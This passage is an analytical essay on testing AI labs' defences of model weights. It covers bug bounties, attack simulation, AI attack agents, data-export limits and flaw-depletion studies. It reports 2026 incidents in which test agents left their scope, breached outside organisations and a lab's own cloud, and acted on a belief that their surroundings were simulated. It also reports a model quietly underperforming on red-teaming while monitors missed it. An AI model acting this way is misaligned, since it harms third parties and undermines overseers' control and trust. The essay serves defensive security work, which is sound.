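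The four runs make it more likely that someone will notice a thief using the account, but the account can still reach the weights until the lab removes the permission. GitLab says its purple-team operations are not penetration tests and don't aim to produce a list of vulnerabilities. The defenders also know that the attack is coming, so the exercise tests their logs and rules, but not whether anyone would have looked at an overnight alert. GitLab treated purple teaming as preparation for covert operations for a similar reason.

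### What the bug bounties cover

Even a large company has few professional attackers on staff, and a bounty brings in many more. According to heise online's *Google*, Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's infrastructure bounty covers only flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and jailbreak reports go to a separate address. Researchers must demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw and gives a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

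In March 2025, OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty programme from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. It now runs a second bounty for certain ways of abusing its models, but assigns anything that gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions to the security programme.

Google (2023) included model theft in its reward criteria, and in October 2025 the company set up a separate bounty for its AI products. SecurityWeek reports that the top standard reward in the new programme is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Model theft earns up to $5,000 (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*), while Google now pays up to $1.5 million for an attack on Android. A researcher who reached the weights through a serious cloud flaw might earn more under another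 Google programme. Still, $5,000 is very little for something a thief would value so highly, and it suggests that Google doesn't rely on bounty hunters to find the routes to its weights.

### Why outsiders seldom reach the training cluster

Suppose a bounty hunter tried to follow the laptop example at Anthropic. The hunter may not trick an employee into opening a file or attack anyone else's account, so the engineer's logged-in session is off limits. Exclusions also cover getting help from a friend on the staff and planting bad code in a software package the lab depends on. If the hunter still found a way in, they would have to stop as soon as they had enough evidence to prove the flaw, without downloading any data. The report would then cover one weakness, and nobody would learn what an attacker could reach through it.

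These rules are sensible, because a lab can't tell a well-meaning stranger near its weights from a thief until it is too late, and its customers wouldn't want hundreds of strangers reading their data. But the rules limit the bounty to roughly the first step of an attack path.

Bounties are also limited by which systems they cover. Google's main bounty includes almost everything on deepmind.com, but the rules cover web services that handle fairly sensitive user data. A training cluster is not a public website, and an outsider on the internet generally can't send requests to it. The bounty is useful evidence about the public side of a lab, such as its login pages and the servers that answer customers' queries, where an intruder might well start.

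Labs could give invited outsiders deeper access to their systems. Google holds live hacking events for selected researchers. At a June 2025 event on its cloud products, they filed 130 reports and earned $1.6 million, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A lab could give a similar group an ordinary engineer's account in a copy of its cluster, with dummy files in place of weights. This would be close to a penetration test with a few dozen testers.

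### Fewer finds and more reports

A month with few bounty reports may mean that researchers have moved to other programmes, even if many flaws remain. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards can hardly make up for it. If the chance halves with each find while the reward grows by half, the expected payment drops by a quarter each time. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. New researchers bring different skills to a programme and find flaws that earlier ones missed.

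Later work on HackerOne data supports part of this. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found that older programmes receive fewer valid reports. They also estimated that a 1% rise in rewards brings only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports, so doubling rewards would add roughly 7% to 15%. OpenAI's fivefold increase may do more to attract a few rare experts than to increase the number of valid reports.

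So a drop in reports may mean that the lab has no easy flaws left or that researchers have lost interest. Google's results suggest that who takes part matters a great deal. Its cloud bounty handled 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid about $3.6 million, according to VPN Central's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*. That is about $2,000 a report, compared with about $12,300 at the June event. Google invited proven researchers to the event, so part of the difference comes from the researchers rather than the format.

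AI has since made reports much easier to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports it received that year looked like careless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports were genuine. The project, whose volunteers read these reports, stopped paying bounties in early 2026.

Google still pays bounties, but after a surge of AI-assisted reports, many of them of poor quality or about flaws nobody could exploit, it shifted its Android and Chrome rewards towards quality and real-world impact, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Anthropic may close reports written by an AI or a scanner if they are theoretical or false. Neither company bans AI, and a ban would be a mistake. Fabian cites the growing number of vulnerabilities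 reported through bounties as evidence that AI gives less skilled people abilities that only elite groups used to have. Requiring a working attack moves the work of checking from the lab to the reporter. But AI can increasingly produce working attacks too, so the lab may receive reports of more real flaws than its engineers can fix.

### Blind spots and awkward targets

Critics of in-house testing say that a permanent team gradually comes to think like its colleagues. Familiarity with the lab's systems makes the team fast, but it also leads members to accept the engineers' beliefs about which barriers are solid, and after three years they stop testing those barriers.

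Companies have found some ways to counter this. Google rotates subject experts into its red team. GitLab's *Opportunistic Attacks* describes Club Red, a programme in which employees from any department can propose a way to break in. GitLab also starts from the methods of a real attack group, which forces its team to try things it wouldn't have thought of. The team has found at least one flaw outside its own company's assumptions. In 2024 it discovered a way around a control in Okta software, which many companies use to check who is logging in.

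But colleagues who rotate in, though they know more about other parts of the company, may still share its beliefs about how safe the central parts are, and only outsiders correct for that. OpenAI's outside testing includes SpecterOps, a bug bounty and voluntary work with the US and British governments, whose testers OpenAI lets examine its products from end to end. A lab with only a standing team would have reason to hire new attackers now and then, which is the periodic assessment that some advocates of continuous testing see as outdated.

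The other objection is that a red team's superiors can steer it away from unwelcome findings. The team manager's boss may not want to hear, a week before a launch, that an ordinary engineer can read the weights. The boss can prevent that test without forbidding it, by suggesting that the team look at the office network this quarter. Performance measures can have the same effect by accident. A team judged on how fast it gains control, as Microsoft's is, has a reason to keep taking the quickest route and avoid slow, difficult targets.

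Courtesy to employees can also leave gaps in testing. A 2024 version of GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* let employees choose whether the team could involve their laptops in simulated attacks, and change their minds later. That protects people's privacy, but a real intruder could start with someone who had opted out.

A published method makes it harder to steer a red team without anyone noticing. GitLab's team keeps a chart of every attack technique it has used across all its operations, so a long-neglected technique shows up as a gap. The chart doesn't track systems, so a team could fill it in completely without attacking the most valuable target. An AI lab would also need a list showing when the team last attacked each system that holds weights and who turned down any request to do so. If that list went straight to the board, an executive could still protect an awkward system, but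 the board would have a written record of the refusal.

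## The case for automated testing

A script from a purple-team session is useful only if somebody keeps running it. Suppose a lab makes 200 changes a week to its permissions, networks and machines, and a skilled tester needs ten hours to check each change for new vulnerabilities. Checking them all would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time testers. Advocates of automated testing conclude that only software can retest everything after every change.

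Small changes that look harmless to the people who approve them can also combine to open an attack path. For example, one team might let an automated account start jobs on a shared cluster, and a week later another team might connect that cluster to a storage system that holds weights. OpenAI argues in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because production environments change quickly and gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

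Software has long been able to repeat known attacks with little effort. AI models can now also search for new ones, which used to take a skilled person, and attackers can use the same models. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) argued that AI should help defenders find weaknesses, understand how they combine and fix them "at machine speed". OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this because it sells such models, but the argument holds whichever company's models a lab uses.

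### Breach-and-attack simulation, step by step

BAS software works from a library of attack techniques. Vendors commonly organise their libraries by ATT&CK, a free public catalogue that the American research non-profit MITRE compiles from reports of real attacks. Each technique in ATT&CK has a number, such as T1530 for taking data from cloud storage. A lab can use these numbers to compare results from different tools and see which techniques it has never tried.

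The lab installs simulators, small programs that carry out attack techniques, on machines it chooses. These might be a staff laptop, a machine in the training cluster and a rented computer outside the network. To test data theft, the simulator in the cluster sends a file to the one outside. The lab controls both ends, so no data reaches anyone else.

The simulator replaces the payload, the part of an attack that does the damage, with a harmless substitute. A dummy file stands in for the weights, and a ransomware test encrypts only files that the simulator created. After each run, the simulator removes whatever it added so that the next one starts from the same conditions.

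The software then works out what happened. The simulator records whether its action succeeded, and the software searches the lab's logs and alerts for a matching entry. Each run gets one of four results:

- Blocked: a control stopped the action.
- Alerted: the action succeeded, but the defenders received an alert.
- Logged: the action succeeded and left a record, but nobody received an alert.
- Missed: the action succeeded and left no trace that the software could find.

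Timing can distort these results. If a cloud service delivers its logs after five minutes and the software checks after two, the software will count a late alert as missing.

Suppose a lab runs four attack techniques every night. On Tuesday afternoon, an engineer moves the storage logs to a cheaper system, which puts the account name in a field called "principal" instead of "user". The detection rule still searches the "user" field, finds it empty and never fires.

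| Simulated technique | Monday night | Tuesday night | Wednesday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a stolen key from outside the cluster | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a dummy weight file through an account that never reads weights | Alerted | Logged | Alerted |
| Send a large dummy file to an outside address | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the same file in small pieces over several hours | Missed | Missed | Missed |

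The broken rule produces no error message, so the people watching for alerts notice nothing wrong on Tuesday night. On Wednesday morning, they see that the nightly run's result has changed from "alerted" to "logged", which means the record still arrives and the fault must lie between the record and the alert. An engineer corrects the field name, and Wednesday's run confirms the repair. Without the nightly run, the rule might have stayed broken until the next purple-team session or a real theft.

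Breach and attack simulation (BAS) is very good at catching this kind of silent failure because it can repeat the same four attacks every night for a year, which no human team would do.

### What a high score leaves out

On Monday the lab's defences caught three of four techniques, a score of 75%. Adding 16 easy techniques that the defences already block would raise the score to 95%, but a thief could still send the weights out in small pieces.

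Even an honestly measured score covers only known techniques. MITRE builds ATT&CK from attacks that somebody noticed and described, so a method that a state hacking group has kept secret won't be in it. One entry can also cover many variants, so a lab that blocks one way of stealing passwords may miss another. A defence might also react differently to a real payload than to the harmless one used in the test.

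The starting points are artificial as well. A simulator in the training cluster tests what an attacker could do once inside, but not whether an attacker could get in. The lab also can't install a simulator on a machine it doesn't know about, such as a forgotten server with an old copy of the weights.

More importantly, BAS mostly tests the steps in an attack path one at a time. A library of 200 techniques gives 200 results, but there are more than 1.5 billion ways to chain four different techniques in order. Most of those chains make no sense. Some tools, including MITRE's free Caldera, can build sensible ones by using what one step finds in the next. But they can use only the steps in their library, and the weakness that matters may be unique to one lab, like the careless permission in the laptop example. A high BAS score is therefore good evidence that the lab's alarms work against a list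 of known actions, but very weak evidence that no path to the weights exists.

### How an AI attack agent works

An AI attack agent consists of a model, tools such as a command line and a network scanner, and a loop that connects them. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. A person sets the starting point, the goal and the limits.

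Suppose a lab starts an agent on an engineer's laptop and instructs it to copy a dummy file from weight storage. The agent first maps the accounts, machines and permissions it can see from there. It finds that the engineer can change the settings of an automated account, and hypothesizes that this account can read more than the engineer can. To test this, it runs a small job under that account. If the job can open weight storage, the agent chains the two weaknesses together. If not, it returns to the map and tries another account.

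In the last step, the agent should repeat the whole chain from a clean start to confirm that it works, because models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, as the maintainers of curl found. A separate program can then check whether the dummy file arrived, so nobody has to trust the agent's own account.

OpenAI's technical report describes how agents can share discoveries and combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that someone assessing each weakness separately wouldn't see. OpenAI's internal red team already has agents try to break rules that should always hold, and the report recommends that organisations do this continuously. A rule such as "no staff laptop can reach weight storage" stays the same even if engineers rebuild half the cluster, so nobody has to rewrite the test, and running it with a better model makes it harder to pass.

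The leading labs have started to use agents in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes having pre-release models try to escape the software that isolates its test environments, so that the company can find and patch weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that in October 2026 the company used its strongest models to red-team the containment around its training and evaluation systems. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would work alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models to test its defences. Cathedral brings new ideas about where to look for weaknesses, but the attacks will still depend on OpenAI's models.

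It's less clear how continuous this testing is. In its August report, OpenAI describes initial assessments through its existing red-team processes, with more work under way towards continuous testing by agents. It also describes the October exercise as "high-compute", so a thorough search can cost far more than a nightly BAS run, even if it's cheaper than hiring 50 people.

An agent's failure to find anything is also hard to interpret. If it has a 30% chance of finding a certain path in any one run, ten independent runs would all miss the path less than 3% of the time. But runs of the same model aren't really independent. A model that overlooks a kind of flaw once will probably overlook it again, so the chance that all ten runs miss the path is probably higher than 3%.

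The agent may also hold back effort. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A lab can plant a weakness of known difficulty and check that the agent finds it. This would expose an agent that is incapable or not trying, but not one that reports the planted flaw and withholds a real one.

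### When test agents leave their scope

The main danger is that an agent attacks something without permission. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked real systems or people outside the exercise. Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

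In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described, the tests measured how well models can hack, not how strong a lab's own defences are. But an agent that tests a lab's network has the same kind of goal, and may also run without the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking, so the same mistakes in managing the test could cause the same harm.

Some of the mistakes were simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. It attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that supplied the test environment. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

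Anthropic found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 old test runs. Six of those runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A failure that rare would probably not show up in a few dozen trial runs, but it is likely when a lab runs a test many thousands of times. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, so at least one intrusion had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

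AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI also had not told the agents not to use the connection against real people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

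AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of an alert and found no resulting harm. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring of the test itself. AISI adds that in several cases only a vigilant person had stopped the agent from succeeding.

OpenAI's isolation was stronger, since its agents had no direct internet access, but they could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents misusing this service, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the service failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI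 models and data. OpenAI didn't detect the activity that led it to discover the breach until July 19, three weeks after the first alert.

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself, gaining administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and reading 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. OpenAI already had an internal red team, a contract with SpecterOps and a bug bounty, yet the agents used flaws that even the software's maker hadn't known about. This is evidence that agents find flaws other methods miss, although OpenAI obtained it by accident and partly through a breach of another company. Axios also reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately in the near future.

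Anthropic admitted in an August post that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other defense prevented the incidents. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope, and no live monitor stopped the runs.

The same partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at all three companies involved one supplier. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own environment, so the supplier's set-up doesn't explain it. Still, the report shows a risk of sharing outside testers. Using the same supplier makes results easier to compare across labs, but one wrong setting can affect all of them.

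Better management would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the models' behavior also contributed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still too high for a lab to rely on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise and stop.

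Sophos, a security company, points out that when a firm uses a model to test its own systems, giving the model permission to attack one target doesn't confine the model to that target. It may attack the firm's suppliers without anyone's permission. For an AI lab, the supplier might be the cloud company that hosts its training cluster.

### Rules for running attack agents

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models after the incidents. It resumed them once it had rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards, and it applies the same rules to itself.

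By default, the agent must run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model examine the sandbox beforehand and try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside another sandbox. AISI used to grant internet access by default in its cyber tests but now requires staff to justify it.

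Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, but a claim may then be false, and a model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat a real company's website as part of the test.

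During the run, a monitor that has been given the test's scope must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run. Anthropic's monitor blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the past incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, it accepted the argument that the surroundings were simulated. Some checks, such as a list of permitted addresses, should therefore not depend on what the agent writes.

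Somebody must also be able and willing to stop the run. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a correct idea of its source, but let the agents continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. It's also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

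EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, a modest increase for a lab that wants to leave agents running all year.

Labs should also clean up between runs, since agents can build on what earlier ones leave behind. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that another agent had created. At OpenAI, a different model found material from earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

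Some of these rules are hard to apply when a lab tests its own network. Anthropic tells its partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that can't solve a task tend to look for other routes. In OpenAI's test, for example, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while coordinating their attacks. But a lab testing its own defences hopes there is no solution, so it has to give the agent an acceptable way to give up, with a time limit and a clear statement that "no path found" is a good answer. In the January incident, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A planted weakness also helps, since it gives the agent something legitimate to find.

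Isolating the agent is the harder problem. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't test the lab's real identity system, and an agent with access to that system could damage it or escape through it. A much safer approach would be to build a sealed copy of the lab's network with dummy files, let the agent attack the copy freely, and repeat only the successful attacks on the real network, with a person approving each step. But the copy would have to include every permission on the real network, even those added in a hurry, because the agent would miss any attack path that depends on a missing permission.

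## The case that testing of any frequency gives limited assurance

A lab could run every test described so far and still not know whether its weights are safe. Sceptics of testing conclude that lasting assurance must come from how a system is built, and that testing more often helps less than its advocates think.

People who hold this view argue that if testers reach the weights, the lab learns that an attack path exists, but if they fail, it learns only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about programs around 1970, observing that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none.

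A large system gains new flaws as it changes. Suppose a lab's changes open two new attack paths a month, and testers find and close a quarter of all open paths each month. The number left open settles at six. If the testers find and close half of them each month, it settles at two. More testing lowers the number but never brings it to zero.

A capable state may also know of flaws that no tester knows about. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, acknowledges in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry never expected to eliminate working attacks. The industry aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and a leading intelligence service comes close to having such a budget.

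Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that an attacker needs only one flaw, whereas defenders need to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally obscure flaws. If the defenders fix 100 of them and an attacker independently finds one, there is a 90% chance that the defenders haven't fixed it. The chance is much lower if everybody tends to find the same flaws. One reader, Thor Lancelot Simon, raised this objection from experience, and Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and hadn't received enough study.

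If this is right, a lab needs a system that protects the weights even after an attacker has taken over part of it. Critics of "penetrate and patch" reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. Teams working for the US military kept breaking into shared computers, programmers patched the holes, and later teams found new ones. The critics wanted security to depend on a part of the system small enough to examine completely.

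### Whether finding flaws uses them up

The argument's weakest assumption is that there are always more flaws to find. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, the bug-bounty company HackerOne contrasts a program that has six flaws, where fixing one makes a real difference, with a program that has 6,000, where it makes almost none. If flaws are scarce, enough testing should eventually find them all.

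In a paper first presented in 2004, Rescorla checked whether people find fewer flaws in software as it ages. The data came from a public NIST database and, after cleaning, covered 1,391 flaws in widely used programs. Rescorla first looked at four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999.

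Even with assumptions that favoured depletion, the best estimate was that it would take about 2.5 years for half the flaws to disappear. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to responding to them.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced each flaw through the code's history to find out when it appeared. Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the code when the study began in May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws, which would leave about 40.

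This is fairly good evidence that flaws in old code run out, but slowly. The median older flaw survived at least 2.6 years after the study began, close to Rescorla's best case. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had found faster depletion in a smaller data set, so the estimate became less optimistic with more data.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so a drop in reports might mean only that fewer people searched. After the discovery of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, people found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in it by the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). OpenSSL had few known flaws before Heartbleed mostly because people had not looked hard for them.

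Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both. But new code did not become reliably safer, and a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than seven years.

### What AI found in old code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD. The code dates from 1998, so the flaw went undetected through almost all of Ozment and Schechter's study period and two further decades of scrutiny.

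The flaw shows why ordinary tests miss bugs that normal traffic never triggers. When another computer reported which data it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. If an attacker sent a start value about two billion away from any real one, the arithmetic overflowed and the system treated the number as both too low and too high. It then deleted a list entry, tried to write to it, and crashed. The model found the flaw and several dozen other problems in about a thousand runs, for less than $20,000 in total.

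One old flaw is consistent with Ozment and Schechter's model, which predicted that about a third of the old flaws remained. But it shows that reports can stop because people have found everything their methods can find. A new method can then find many more flaws. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found. Two versions later, it fixed 271 found by the stronger Mythos Preview.

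Mozilla still thinks that "the defects are finite". It had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that there is a limit to how strange the flaws can be in programs designed for people to understand. If AI makes all such flaws easy to find, attackers lose the advantage they gained by spending months looking for one. Mozilla adds that its argument could fail if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to follow.

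Later figures are inconclusive. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is fewer than the earlier 271, but the model was different and Firefox had changed. Firefox 159 alone contained 167 security fixes, as TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports. However, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that the counts aren't a reliable measure of security, because Mozilla now publishes separate notices for the kind of flaws it used to group together.

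The 2026 discoveries are stronger evidence that somebody can hold flaws no tester knows about. By April, Anthropic had used an AI model to find thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, and the makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic was reporting the flaws, but a state that got such a model first could have kept them secret. One flaw was in the kind of software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines separate. It let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, although the model couldn't turn this into a working attack. A lab that rents its cluster depends on such software, which its own red team may not be allowed to attack.

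Depletion also matters less for a lab's own settings than for shared software. Thousands of people search Firefox for flaws, and one repair protects every user, whereas only the lab can find its own carelessly set permissions, and it creates new ones every week. In a mailing-list reply to Rescorla, a practitioner posting as lists at notatla.org.uk (2004) wrote that configuration flaws were easy to find and that there was no prospect of running out.

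### A limit on outgoing data

Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the network that holds them can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying all the weights out then takes at least 200 days, whether the attacker got in with a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a flaw nobody else has discovered.

A limit would help against the slow transfer that the nightly simulation missed. A thief who avoids the alarms could finish in hours without a limit, but would need more than six months with one. That gives the defenders time to notice by some other means, and a newer model may have made the stolen one less valuable by then.

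Roy Rinberg, who helped teach Harvard's first AI safety course, explains that this works because model weights are very large and text outputs are small. Ten gigabytes holds more than three million pages of text, so a modest serving system could stay under the limit. A busy one would need a higher limit, which would shorten the 200 days.

Anthropic uses such limits. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the first version preliminary and says Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time. Anthropic wants the limits to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who has already compromised much of the rest of its systems.

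The same idea applies on a smaller scale to attack agents. Under Anthropic's rules for cyber tests, the keys for using the model should stay outside the sandbox, where an agent that took over the entire sandbox still couldn't read them.

Studies that count flaws don't measure defenses that make many flaws harder to exploit without removing them, such as the random memory layouts that OpenBSD's developers added. Ozment and Schechter point out that their figures therefore probably understate how much OpenBSD's security improved.

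A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an intruder from altering the weights in place, though, or an employee from carrying a disk out of the building. It also does little to protect research ideas, which may fit in a file of a few megabytes.

### The limit needs testing too

Advocates of testing reply that a limit works only if it is configured correctly. A lab has to move weights between clusters and send them to the cloud companies that host its models, so it makes exceptions to the limit, and an attacker will look for those first. Somebody may also add a network link that bypasses the limit. The incidents in Anthropic's cyber tests showed how this can happen, since everyone involved thought the test environment had no internet access when it did.

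The 200-day figure also assumes that a thief copies uncompressed weights from a single cluster, and either assumption can fail without the thief exceeding any limit. If ten clusters each hold a copy of the weights and each has its own limit of 10 gigabytes, a thief who controls them all can take a different tenth from each and finish in 20 days. A thief might also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 50 days from a single cluster.

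This reply is correct, and it changes the tester's job. Instead of searching for every possible way in, the tester checks a few stated properties after each change. For the data limit, the checks might look like this:

| Property | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 gigabytes leaves in a day, across all clusters | Send 11 gigabytes of dummy data in small pieces from several accounts and clusters | More than 10 gigabytes arrives |
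| All outgoing data passes through the metered gateway | Try to reach an outside computer from every type of machine | A connection bypasses the gateway |
| Nobody can raise the limit alone | Submit a change with one approval | The change takes effect |
| If the meter fails, traffic stops | Switch off the meter in a copy of the network | Data keeps flowing |

These tests still can't prove that the limit is impossible to bypass, and the gateway's own software may have flaws. But examining the gateway is far less work than examining the lab's whole network, and the lab can simplify the gateway further. Ten gigabytes a day is less than one megabit a second, so a lab could use a physically slow connection as the only route out, and an attacker couldn't speed it up even by taking over every computer behind it.

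This is a good argument for building such limits, but it does little to justify neglecting ordinary testing. Most labs will have many systems without a strong limit for years, and testers find real weaknesses in those systems.

### Anthropic's ambitious security projects

Anthropic's progress on its roadmap shows how hard these designs are to build. In February 2026, the company set a goal of starting one to three "moonshot" security projects by April 1. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old roadmap versions, lists the candidates. One would have made all staff, including researchers, use models through a controlled interface instead of handling the raw weights.

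On April 2, Anthropic reported that it had started two projects. One was a small prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic planned to list the necessary parts, with cost and time estimates, by May 15. The other was a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, due by September 30.

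On May 5, Anthropic moved the May 15 date to September 30. It wanted the staff to work on its broader programme of hardening measures, which it expected to improve safety more. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. So Anthropic takes isolation seriously but still chose to fix many ordinary weaknesses first.

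In an update on October 19, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the isolation project. It had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun to add some of the controls it had listed to its working systems. It had given other work priority over the physical protection in the original plan. It now plans to run some inference systems, which produce models' answers, in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference systems are probably easier to isolate than research clusters, where staff constantly change code and move data.

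The verification project was more successful, producing a prototype that now runs on Anthropic's live systems and checks that outputs come from the expected weights. This complements a data limit because it could reveal that an intruder had swapped or altered the weights, however they got in. While building the prototype, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, the pieces of text that models read and write. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless error.

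Anthropic has since removed the moonshot goal from its list. The main remaining security goal is the hardening programme, which the company expanded in October to include data-centre and platform security. The public version gives no date for isolating either the inference systems or the research clusters, though Anthropic redacts some details to avoid helping attackers.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic can change the roadmap at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The record partly supports this. Anthropic postponed the inventory by four and a half months and left out most of the physical protection, but it announced the new date before the old one had passed, and anyone can compare the versions in its archive.

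## How quickly a test result goes out of date

A year-old penetration test would still be fairly good evidence about a lab's defences if the lab had changed nothing since. Advocates of continuous testing think labs change so quickly that the result is worth little within a few months. Advocates of periodic assessment can reply that most changes have nothing to do with security. The two sides disagree about how often a change opens an attack path, and labs don't publish that figure.

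### How fast companies change their software

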